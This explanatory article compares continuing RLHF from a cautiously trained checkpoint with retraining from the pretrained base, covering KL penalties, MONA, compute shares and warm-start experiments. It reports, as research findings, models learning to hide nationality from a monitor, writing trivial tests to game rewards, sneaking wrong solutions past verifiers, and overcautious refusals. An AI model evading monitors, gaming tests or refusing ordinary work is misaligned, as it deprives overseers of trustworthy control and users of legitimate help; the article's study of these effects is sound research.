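# Continuing from a conservative checkpoint or retraining from the pretrained base when oversight improves

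## The choice between two starting points

Developers build a large language model in stages, saving copies of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, along the way. A developer who later wants the model to behave differently can continue training the newest copy, or return to an older one and repeat the stages that followed it. In AI safety, this choice comes up when a developer has trained a model to avoid some strategies because its overseers could not yet judge them, and the means of judging them have since improved.

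Suppose a developer trains a coding agent and rewards only solutions that human reviewers can follow. The agent learns to sort long lists with a plain routine and to avoid a compact parallel one that runs faster but that no reviewer can check in the time available. Two years later, the developer has review tools that can reliably check the compact routine, and wants an agent that writes such code where it is the better choice. The developer can either continue training the existing agent with the new tools or use them to retrain from the pretrained base model.

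The agent is hypothetical, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured something close to what happens in the first half of the example in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. When reward depended only on the final answer, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When reward also depended on whether a much smaller verifier model accepted the solution, the text stayed readable, but the final model was less accurate than the one rewarded only for correctness, a shortfall they call a "legibility tax".

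Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, describe that tax as a drop in accuracy from roughly 80% to 60%. In their own smaller experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, the checkable model scored 22.3% and the unrestricted solver 57.0%, though they note that part of the gap may be because the checkable model wrote its proofs without reasoning first. When a second model rewrote the solver's finished solutions in checkable form, accuracy stayed at 56.9%. But both teams had answer keys for their training problems. A developer who cannot tell whether an opaque solution is sound has nothing to train the unrestricted solver on, and so has more reason to accept the lower accuracy.

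### How a model reaches this point

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained base continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model prompted for the capital of France may produce more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example answers, after which it outputs "Paris".

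Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model a policy at this stage, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as a set of software tests. Where no such check exists, developers train a reward model on human comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns to give each answer a number R such that the probability of a person preferring A to B is σ(R_A − R_B), where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, a person is equally likely to prefer either answer, and if A scores 2 higher than B, the probability of preferring A is about 88%. Training a reward model this way and then using it to train the policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.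 In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect fresh comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and then retrain the policy.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at any point during training. Developers sometimes also save the optimiser's state, the running statistics that the training algorithm uses to compute its next step. A conservative checkpoint is a model that has been fine-tuned under cautious oversight to avoid strategies its overseers could not judge at the time. An unrestricted checkpoint has not had that fine-tuning, so the pretrained base is always unrestricted.

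Retraining from the pretrained base now means repeating more post-training than it once did. By Lambert's account, OpenAI used about 10,000 supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples for InstructGPT, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The later Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

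### Ways of holding a model back

Most RLHF training already restrains the policy mildly through a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The developer picks a reference policy and subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the trained policy's probabilities move away from the reference's. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference is usually the SFT checkpoint, though *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also allows for the pretrained base. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the policy is penalized for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference. Developers include the penalty because without it a policy can collapse onto a few answers that exploit the reward model's errors. If they make the penalty large enough, it becomes a form of conservative oversight.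 The penalty does not depend on a response's merit, so it is as large for the fast parallel routine as for an equally unusual trick for fooling the reviewers.

Early stopping, in which the developer ends training once the policy has moved a set distance, is a simpler way to get a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that a KL penalty and early stopping had the same effect on the score from a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges. This result may be sensitive to training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that the penalised policies must have learned something different from the early-stopped ones, even where the gold scores did not distinguish them, because they obtained more reward from the reward model they were trained on. That difference matters to anyone who plans to train further.

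Other methods restrict the content of what the model learns. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) credits each action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, which must not draw on what actually happened afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows from it, so an agent can discover a long plan that nobody understands. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It learned to write correct but trivial tests under ordinary reinforcement learning. With MONA it earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests that it had not written.

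Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way will miss excellent strategies that its overseer cannot understand, as well as harmful ones. Their example of an excellent one is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. How much the agent misses depends on the approval rule. Under the strictest rule, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. Under a looser rule, which they expect will often be the right one, the overseer approves a step if the overseer can see why it would help an agent that goes on acting for itself. Under an even looser rule, the overseer has a research team or a prediction market predict whether the step would help.

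The developer can also penalise whatever the overseer cannot verify. Kirchner and colleagues gave a flat reward of −1 to any solution that the verifier scored below its batch average, whether or not the answer was right. Of the rewards they tried, they found this one the most effective for legibility. It is also the closest published match to the coding agent, since a correct solution that fails to convince the overseer gets the same reward as a wrong one.

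Because of these differences, two models that an outsider would describe as equally cautious may pose quite different problems when the developer wants to loosen them two years later. A strong KL penalty keeps a policy near its reference, so continuing from that policy is not very different from restarting from the reference. Penalties on unverifiable answers lower the probability of particular strategies, and can lower it a lot.

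### What can improve

"Oversight improves" covers at least three developments, and they do not all give a developer the same thing to train with.

The reward model may improve because people have supplied more or better comparisons. Iterated RLHF is designed to bring this about, but its new comparisons are between answers from the current policy. A conservative policy seldom produces answers that use the strategies it learned to avoid, so the new reward model is trained on few examples of them. The developer would have to collect such examples elsewhere, perhaps from an unrestricted checkpoint.

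Verifiers may get stronger. Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifiers over several rounds against a model trained to produce wrong solutions that the verifiers would accept, and the attacks needed more and more training to succeed. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the solver's compute withstood every attack within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Those with a thousandth remained open to some attacks until round four. A verifier as large as the solver, however, did not become more robust at all.

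Monitoring may also improve, so that the developer catches bad behaviour more often. Better detection may justify lifting a restriction, but it does not by itself supply a reward for the strategies now permitted. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the monitor is used as a reward, a capable agent may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. In their loan experiment, a model under ordinary reinforcement learning had to summarise applications without mentioning nationality, and it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The monitor may not have caused this, since the result barely changed when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

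### Where training can start again

When the better tools arrive, the developer of the coding agent could begin from any of these:

- The conservative checkpoint, which keeps everything the agent has learned so far, including its avoidance of the compact routine.
- An earlier SFT checkpoint, which already answers questions and follows instructions but has not been through the cautious reinforcement learning. It counts as unrestricted only if the SFT examples were not themselves chosen for caution.
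- The pretrained base, from which the developer repeats both SFT and reinforcement learning.
- A mixture of weights. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, start each round from (1 − η) times the weights with which the previous round began, plus η times those with which it ended. Setting η to 1 continues from the latest policy, and setting it to 0 goes back to where that round began.
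- Random initialisation, which means throwing away pretraining as well.

The literature uses terms for the starting point loosely. Wolf and colleagues describe reinitialising from the "base policy", but they mean the SFT checkpoint, so their experiments do not test a return to the pretrained base. Kirchner and colleagues restarted both solver and verifier from the same initial weights in every round and changed only the verifier's training data. This is a small-scale version of restarting from an earlier point, but they did not compare it with continuing from the previous round's weights.

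Developers using some recent recipes have another option. Lambert describes pipelines in which one SFT checkpoint branches into several specialists, each with its own reinforcement learning, and a final stage trains a single model to reproduce all their skills. If the restriction came only from the coding specialist's training, the developer might retrain that specialist and repeat the final stage.

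A warm start begins training from weights produced by earlier training on a related task. Much of the research on whether warm starts do harm compares them with random initialisation, which hardly anyone would choose for a large language model. Continuing from the conservative checkpoint and returning to the pretrained base are both warm starts. Both networks have been through the same enormous amount of pretraining, and they differ only in the fine-tuning that came after it. Experiments against random initialisation can show that earlier training sometimes reduces plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data or rewards. They do not show whether a comparatively short period of cautious fine-tuning does the same, or whether the pretrained base is free of the problem, so they apply to this choice only by analogy.

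### Conservative and overoptimised checkpoints

A second mismatch between the evidence and the question is the kind of checkpoint researchers have studied. Overoptimisation means raising the reward model's score while the quality it stands for levels off or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy does improve on the measured objective, but that objective was not quite the right one. The usual symptoms are padded, overconfident answers, or rare tokens that happen to score highly with the reward model.

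A conservative checkpoint may behave well by any measure its overseers can apply, but it lacks strategies that they could not approve. The developer has to get the model to do something it now rarely or never does, rather than train out bad habits as with an overoptimised checkpoint. This is difficult because reinforcement learning can reward only what the policy produces. If the agent still writes the compact routine in 1% of its attempts, it has a 47% chance of writing it at least once in 64 attempts at a problem, which would give the developer something to reward using the new review tools. If the rate is 0.01%, the chance falls to 0.6%.

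Entropy and pass@k help measure how far a checkpoint has narrowed. Entropy describes how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, and a policy with low entropy explores little. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Wolf and colleagues warn that continuing from the latest policy risks a collapse in entropy and bad habits that later training cannot remove. Entropy collapse could also affect a conservative checkpoint if cautious rewards have concentrated it on a few approved styles of answer. Lasting bad habits are mainly a risk for overoptimised checkpoints.

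Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of older abilities closely followed the KL divergence between the trained and initial policies (R² = 0.96). This suggests that a checkpoint kept close to its reference by a strong KL penalty should have lost little, and that experiments on policies trained against a flawed reward model for thousands of steps may overstate the harm of continuing from such a checkpoint. A checkpoint shaped by penalties on unverifiable answers could have moved much further from its starting policy, so this result gives no reason to expect that it lost little.

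The two kinds can be hard to tell apart, because a policy can also overoptimise caution. Early chat models refused to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer, apparently reacting to the word "kill". Lambert lists such refusals among the signs of overoptimisation, although he blames the developers' data and guidelines more than RLHF as a method. He adds that models that have already had extensive post-training can be much harder to change, and that for this sort of behaviour it is often best to start from the pretrained base. He offers this as practical advice and does not report an experiment comparing the two routes.

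## What continuing saves and what it carries over

Both routes reuse the same pretraining, and both require new training under better oversight. Continuing from the conservative checkpoint therefore saves at most the fine-tuning that a restart would repeat. This saving was tiny for the first language models trained heavily on reasoning, but it has grown because developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning.

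### Reinforcement learning's share of the compute

*How Well Does RL Scale?* puts the total training cost of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, at about 1.01 times that of their base models. Repeating all of that reinforcement learning would have added about 1% to the total. OpenAI later said that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, which was released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* says this almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training, but notes that public figures are sparse.

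Two reports from December 2025 are more specific. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), on an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. It also attributes the gap between open and closed models partly to open developers' low spending on post-training. That would mean closed developers spend a larger share, but the report has no figures for them. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of fully open models, gives enough detail to calculate a share. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, or roughly 1.04 million GPU-hours. After releasing that version, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of pretraining, not counting the first five days or so of reinforcement learning.

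Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding agents, claims much larger shares. In *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), it reports scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, to the point where post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. For a later agent, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute in *Introducing Composer 2.5* to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company. The additional training may include more pretraining, as it did for the previous version, so the 85% can't be read as the share for reinforcement learning alone. Cursor has an interest in showing how much of its agents is its own work, and neither announcement breaks down the compute.

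Suppose that pretraining a base model took 100 units of compute. Repeating the reinforcement learning would take about 1 unit at the first reasoning models' share, 10 or 11 at the share in the DeepSeek and Olmo reports, and perhaps more than 100 at Composer 1.5's. Continuing saves this amount minus whatever the continuation uses.

Reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the training budget than of the arithmetic operations. Epoch AI assumes that GPUs reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same number of operations costs twice as much in reinforcement learning. A token of reinforcement learning takes only 4/3 as many operations as a token of pretraining, or 5/3 if the developer also runs a reference model to compute a KL penalty, according to the formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training,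 Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Most of the extra time goes to generating answers one token at a time. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments on competition mathematics, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds on average and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds.

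Reinforcement learning's share of the training budget may not keep rising. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) took models of a fixed size, stopped pretraining at different points and spent the rest of a fixed budget on reinforcement learning. Spending nearly everything on pretraining worked best with small budgets, and the best share for reinforcement learning grew with larger ones. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to divide the budget among pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning. In the optimal split, pretraining always gets the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share first rises with the budget and then falls. Both papers describe optimal splits under their own assumptions, so Cursor's figures do not contradict them.

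### What a restart need not repeat

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as only moderately compute-intensive but highly labour-intensive. A developer that restarts from the pretrained base can reuse much of that work. DeepSeek's team, for example, built more than 1,800 training environments and 85,000 prompts, and such materials are as useful for training from the base as from a later checkpoint. The developer can also reuse human comparisons and SFT examples, but has to remove any that taught the caution it now wants to undo.

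Retraining from the same base can also take less compute than the original post-training, because some of that compute went into finding good settings. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times for this purpose. For SFT, it tried four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. A developer who retrains already knows which learning rate worked, and could repeat SFT with a quarter of the compute if that rate still suits the new training.

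How far back the developer goes may matter less than whether it goes back at all. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter search agent that took about 240 GPU-hours of SFT and 1,536 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Redoing both stages from the pretrained base would take only 16% more GPU-hours than redoing the reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint. If the developers of an agent like this suspected that the SFT examples were themselves too cautious, they could settle the question by repeating SFT as well, with little extra compute.

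### When it pays to try continuing first

The developer does not have to commit to one route. It can try continuing, and restart if that fails. Suppose, purely for illustration, that continuing costs 8 units and restarting costs 20. With probability q the continued run stalls short of what the developer wants, and a restart follows. (Few developers publish real costs for both routes, though OpenAI did for its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five.)

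Trying continuation first takes 8 units, and with probability q a restart takes another 20, so the expected total is 8 + 20q. When q is below 0.6, this is less than the 20 units that restarting immediately takes. In general, if continuing takes c units and restarting takes r, continuing first has the lower expected total when q is below 1 − c/r.

That threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If reinforcement learning becomes five times as expensive on both routes, continuing costs 40 and restarting costs 100. The threshold is still 0.6, but a successful continuation now saves 60 units instead of 12. If instead continuing still costs 8, because the developer only needs to retrain one narrow skill, but restarting costs 80, the threshold rises to 0.9.

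The calculation assumes that the developer recognises every stall, but only at the end of the run. If a stalled run is obvious after 2 units, the expected total falls to 8(1 − q) + 22q, and continuing first has the lower total up to q = 0.86. An unnoticed stall is worse than a detected one, because the developer then releases an agent that is less capable than it could have been. If the developer misses half of all stalls and each miss does damage equivalent to 40 units, the expected total becomes 8 + q(10 + 20), and the threshold drops to 0.4.

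A developer could well miss a stall, because a training curve that levels off may mean either that the old training is holding the model back or that the model has reached the limit of what the task and the reward allow. To tell which, the developer would need a restarted run for comparison, which is the expense it was trying to avoid. One compromise is to try both routes on a small model first. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it at 32 billion, so a pilot like this fits normal practice. The developer would still be relying on the untested assumption that a stall in a small model predicts one in a large model.

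### The optimum does not depend on the starting weights

The likelihood of a stall depends on what carries over from the conservative checkpoint. The theory of KL-penalised reinforcement learning gives an exact answer for an idealised case.

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y) for the reference policy's probability, R(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the KL penalty. Training tries to find the policy that maximises

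J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference.

The probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this constraint in the standard way, by adding a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

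R(y) − β(log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging for π(y) gives the optimum:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This factor rises steeply with reward when β is small and stays close to 1 when β is large. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call this form of distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that control theorists published related results in 2005 and 2007.

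The starting weights appear nowhere in this formula. They could still matter if there were several optima and the start decided which one training found, but there is only one. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewrites the objective as

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π_opt and negative otherwise. So if the developer uses the pretrained base as the reference, a run from the conservative checkpoint and a run from the base have the same optimal policy.

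### The reference brings the old reward with it

Things change if the developer uses the conservative checkpoint as the reference, as often happens by default when a new round of training measures its KL penalty from wherever it began. Suppose that the cautious training reached its own optimum, with the base as its reference. Then the conservative policy is proportional to π_base(y) exp(R_old(y)/β_old). Putting that in place of π_ref gives a new optimum proportional to

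π_base(y) exp(R_old(y)/β_old + R_new(y)/β_new)

The old reward is added to the new one, each divided by its own penalty strength. If the old reward lowered the score of solutions that reviewers could not check, that reduction still applies in full at the new optimum.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about which answers are good, and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, a developer who uses the conservative checkpoint as the reference still counts the old reviewers' judgements as evidence, even though the reason for retraining was that those reviewers could not judge the strategy in question.

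The coding agent from the first example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it can sort a list in two ways, and the base model writes a compact parallel routine 1% of the time and a plain one 99%. The old reward scored the compact routine 5β lower, which multiplies its odds by e^−5, or about 1/148, and reduces its probability to about 0.007%. The new review tools confirm that the compact routine is sound and fast, and the new reward scores it 6β higher than the plain one. With this same new reward, the best policy writes the compact routine 80% of the time if the reference is the base, but 2.7% of the time if the reference is the conservative checkpoint, because the old penalty offsets all but β of the new advantage.

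A mild reward penalty can produce a shift of 5β. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 in some of their experiments on grade-school mathematics, where the reward for a correct answer went up to 2. With that β, a reward difference of 0.25 is enough. A stronger KL penalty during the cautious training would have left less to undo, because R_old/β_old shrinks as β_old grows.

Ackermann and colleagues also derive that if the reward stays the same and the developer resets the reference to the latest policy after each round, the optimum after k rounds is the same as for a single round with a penalty of β/k, because the k copies of the reward add up. If the developer improves the reward model between rounds, the rewards from its successive versions add up in the same way, including the mistakes in the earlier ones.

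### Starting weights and reference are separate choices

A developer can start training from one checkpoint and use a different one as the reference for the KL penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, has three policies in its formula: the one being updated, the slightly older copy that generates the answers, and the reference. Because the reference only supplies probabilities for the penalty, it can be any saved checkpoint with the same vocabulary, and the choice doesn't change the compute needed. The starting point and the reference can each be either the conservative checkpoint or the pretrained base, which gives four combinations.

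| Starting weights | Reference | Rewards in the optimum | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | Old and new | Cheapest to set up, but the old caution persists |
| Conservative | Unrestricted | New only | Saves the repeated fine-tuning, but the penalty also pulls against useful things the model learned |
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | New only | The model relearns everything under the new reward |
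| Unrestricted | Conservative | Old and new | The developer pays for a restart and still aims at the old caution |

The approach in the second row may offer the best of both in some cases, but it can also erode useful behaviour. The old reward taught the agent to write code that compiles and passes its tests, as well as to avoid the compact routine, and an unrestricted reference has had none of that training. The new reward therefore has to reinforce anything the developer wants to keep. If it covers only sorting and similar tasks, the KL penalty will slowly draw the agent's other behaviour back towards the reference.

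The pretrained base is an awkward reference in practice because it does not reliably answer questions, so staying close to it partly means not answering. An SFT checkpoint without the cautious training is a more natural choice if the developer has kept one. A developer who has kept the old reward model could instead leave the conservative checkpoint as the reference and subtract the old score, scaled by β_new/β_old, from the new reward. The subtraction would cancel the old caution exactly only if the checkpoint had learned the old reward exactly. It would also remove the useful parts of the old reward unless the new one repeats them.

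Many developers now avoid the issue by using little or no KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics, and Ackermann and colleagues note that the Olmo and GLM-4.5 teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. With β at zero, the optimum no longer depends on the reference policy or, through it, on the old reward. But the optimum may no longer be unique. If the reward is 1 for code that passes the tests and 0 otherwise, a policy that always writes the plain routine scores 1, and so does one that always writes the compact routine. The reward doesn't favor either policy, so an agent that starts out avoiding the compact routine will probably go on avoiding it. The choice of starting weights therefore matters more than it did with the penalty. To change the habit, the developer would have to reward speed as well.

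### A strategy has to appear before training can reward it

So far the argument concerns where training should end up. Getting there also requires the policy to produce the strategy now and then.

At the 1% rate used earlier, the compact routine had a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts. If the cautious training divided that rate by e^5, the chance falls to about 0.4%, and the developer needs about 10,300 attempts, rather than 69, for an even chance of seeing the routine at least once. The *Glasseek* run had 100 steps with 16 prompts each and eight attempts per prompt, or 12,800 attempts in all. In a run of that size, if every prompt allowed the routine and its probability stayed at its starting value, the developer could expect to see it 128 times from the unrestricted start and less than once from the conservative one.

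GRPO can't reinforce a strategy that the policy never samples. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose the plain routine earns 1 and the compact one earns 2. If the compact routine appears once in a group of eight, the average is 1.125. The compact answer gets an advantage of +0.875 and each plain answer gets −0.125, so the update strongly favors the compact routine. If all eight answers use the plain routine and earn 1, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. If the plain answers vary in quality, the policy learns to prefer the better ones but still learns nothing about the compact routine, however highly the new reward would have scored it.

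Common sampling settings can make this worse. Developers often generate answers with top-p or top-k sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends such sampling during reinforcement learning because it keeps very unlikely tokens out of the training data, and applies the same cut-off to the policy during updates. If the token that opens the compact routine falls below the cut-off, the routine cannot appear, however many answers are sampled.

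Even with unlimited sampling, a suppressed strategy recovers slowly at first. Language models turn raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The slope of the expected reward with respect to option a's raw score is therefore π(a) times the amount by which R(a) exceeds the average reward. For the same reward advantage, the slope is about 148 times smaller for an option with a probability of 0.007% than for one at 1%. In the two-option example, plain gradient ascent with exact slopes would take well over a hundred times as long to bring the compact routine back to 1% as to raise it from 1% to 50%. Measuring the KL penalty against an unrestricted reference does not solve this, because the slope of the penalty also contains the factor π(a).

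The developer can supply the missing strategy through a short round of SFT on compact routines, written by people or sampled from an unrestricted checkpoint. This could raise the strategy's probability enough for reinforcement learning to increase it further. The developer has to know what is missing, which is easy in the sorting case because the routine is the reason for the retraining. It is much harder when the cautious training has also suppressed strategies that nobody has thought of.

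The developer can also use the two checkpoints to test for a likely stall before training starts. This involves taking a compact routine from another source, computing the probability each checkpoint gives to that exact text, and dividing the conservative checkpoint's probability by the unrestricted one's. A ratio near 1 suggests that the cautious training had little effect on the routine, and a ratio of 1/148 or less is a warning of a stall. Each program is only one way to carry out the strategy, so the developer should test many versions. The test takes very little compute, but the developer must have kept an unrestricted checkpoint.

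### Where the theory fails

The formula describes the policy that unlimited, perfect training would produce. Real runs stop after hundreds or thousands of steps, usually well short of the optimum, which leaves the policy closer to its starting weights. Those weights therefore influence the result even when the reference is the pretrained base. The conservative checkpoint probably never reached the optimum of the old reward either, so it carries forward only an approximation of R_old/β_old.

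The algorithms also do not maximise this exact objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum but notes that practical methods, including GRPO, optimise approximations of the objective. The DeepSeek team found that one common estimator of the KL penalty distorts updates, particularly for tokens that the current policy considers much less likely than the reference does. These are the tokens that matter when a cautious policy trains against an unrestricted reference. The original estimator could give them enormous weight when they were sampled, which destabilised training until the team corrected it. Ackermann and colleagues also found that two training schedules with the same theoretical optimum scored similarly on the reward they trained on but clearly differently on the true reward.

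The derivation also assumes that training can adjust each answer to each prompt independently, but in a neural network the same weights produce all of them. Penalising the compact sorting routine may make the agent avoid parallel code even on tasks where no reviewer objected to it. Shared weights can also help the developer, because rewarding the routine on the few prompts where it still appears may bring it back on others.

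Finally, the formula uses only probabilities. Two networks with the same output probabilities can still learn at different speeds because their weights differ. The theory therefore can't account for any slowdown in learning that cautious fine-tuning might cause.

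## Supervised experiments comparing warm and fresh starts

Researchers have mostly used image classifiers to study whether past training makes a network worse at learning. Classifiers are small enough to train hundreds of times from different starting points, which allows thorough comparisons. These experiments show that a warm start can do lasting damage, but nearly all of them compare it with a start from random weights.

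### Training on half the data first

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) considered a company that receives new data daily and wants to update yesterday's model instead of training a new one. They simulated this by splitting a set of labelled images into two random halves. The warm-started network trained on one half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together. The fresh network started with random weights and trained on both halves from the beginning.

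They tried three kinds of classifier: ResNet-18, an 18-layer network designed for images; a multilayer perceptron, here a plainer network with three layers; and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. They trained each one with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, they measured these accuracies on held-out images:

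| Classifier | Optimiser | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression | SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |
| Logistic regression | Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The ResNets fitted their training images equally well from either start, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. With Adam, the warm-started ResNet still improved, from 70.5% after the first half of the data to 74.4% after all of it. A fresh network reached 78.0%, so the warm start lost about half of the improvement that the extra data could have brought. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories (35.0% warm against 41.4% fresh with Adam), and almost absent on a set of house-number photographs (93.5% against 93.6%).

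Ash and Adams found that warm starting did no significant damage to logistic regression on any dataset. Logistic regression has a convex loss, so training approaches the same minimum loss from any starting point. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the starting point can affect the result even when the objective has a single optimal policy, as the KL-penalised objective does.

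Ash and Adams then tried to close the gap by testing every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates, letting the settings differ between rounds of training. Some warm-started ResNets matched fresh ones but took about as long to train. Their final weights correlated little with their starting weights, which suggests they had lost most of what they learned in the first round. At one default setting, a warm start took 13.6 minutes and reached 50.8% accuracy, while a fresh start took 34.0 minutes and reached 55.2%.

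Stopping the first round early did not help much either. Ash and Adams saved the ResNet every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and continued from each checkpoint on the full dataset. They found damage even after a first round of only a few epochs. This may not carry over to language models, because these networks began their first round from random weights, and a few epochs probably change a network much more at that stage than after a long pretraining. If it does carry over, even brief cautious fine-tuning could do harm.

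### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams also proposed a remedy that keeps part of the time saved by a warm start. Before each new round of training, it changes every weight θ in the network:

θ_new = λ θ_old + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is small random noise with mean zero. Setting λ to 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting it to 0 gives a fresh start. In practice, the noise comes from the scaled-down weights of a newly initialised network, because different kinds of weights need different amounts of noise.

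Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing its answers much. In a network of L layers that uses ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and has no bias terms or batch normalisation, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the final scores by λ^L. The category with the highest score stays the same, but the scores are closer together.

Suppose the network has three layers and chooses between two categories, and λ is 0.6. The scores shrink to 0.6³, or about 0.22, of their former size. If the right category's score is ahead by 5 for an image from the first round, its probability is 99.3%. After shrinking, it is ahead by 1.08 and its probability is 75%. If the right category's score is behind by 2 for a new image that the network gets wrong, shrinking raises its probability from 12% to 39%.

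The slope of the usual training loss with respect to the difference in scores equals, in magnitude, 1 minus the right category's probability. The slope for the new image is about 130 times as large as the slope for the old one before shrinking, and 2.4 times as large after. Ash and Adams also measured much larger gradients for new images than for familiar ones in warm-started ResNets, and found that shrinking and perturbing the weights evened them out. They suspect that a network trained mainly on the errors it makes on new data learns differently from one trained on all the data at once.

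When a ResNet received CIFAR-10 in increments of 1,000 images, multiplying its weights by λ = 0.6 and adding a little noise gave the same accuracy as starting afresh each time, with much less training. Adding noise alone worked less well. The largest noise setting gave 54.4% accuracy, close to the 55.2% of a fresh start, but training took 165 minutes.

Overconfidence explains at most part of the damage. When Ash and Adams penalised confident outputs during training, warm starts still scored about 3 to 7 percentage points lower than fresh ones. Shrinking only the last layer also lowers confidence, but it did no better than an ordinary warm start.

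Shrinking a language model's weights towards zero would risk losing what it learned in pretraining, but a variant of the method avoids this. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) shrink weights towards their initial values, taking 80% of each weight from its initial value and 20% from its current one. Their initial values are random, but if a developer used the weights of a saved checkpoint instead, the result would be the mixture that Wolf and colleagues use between rounds of RLHF, with η set to 0.2.

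### Fitting new data and generalising from it

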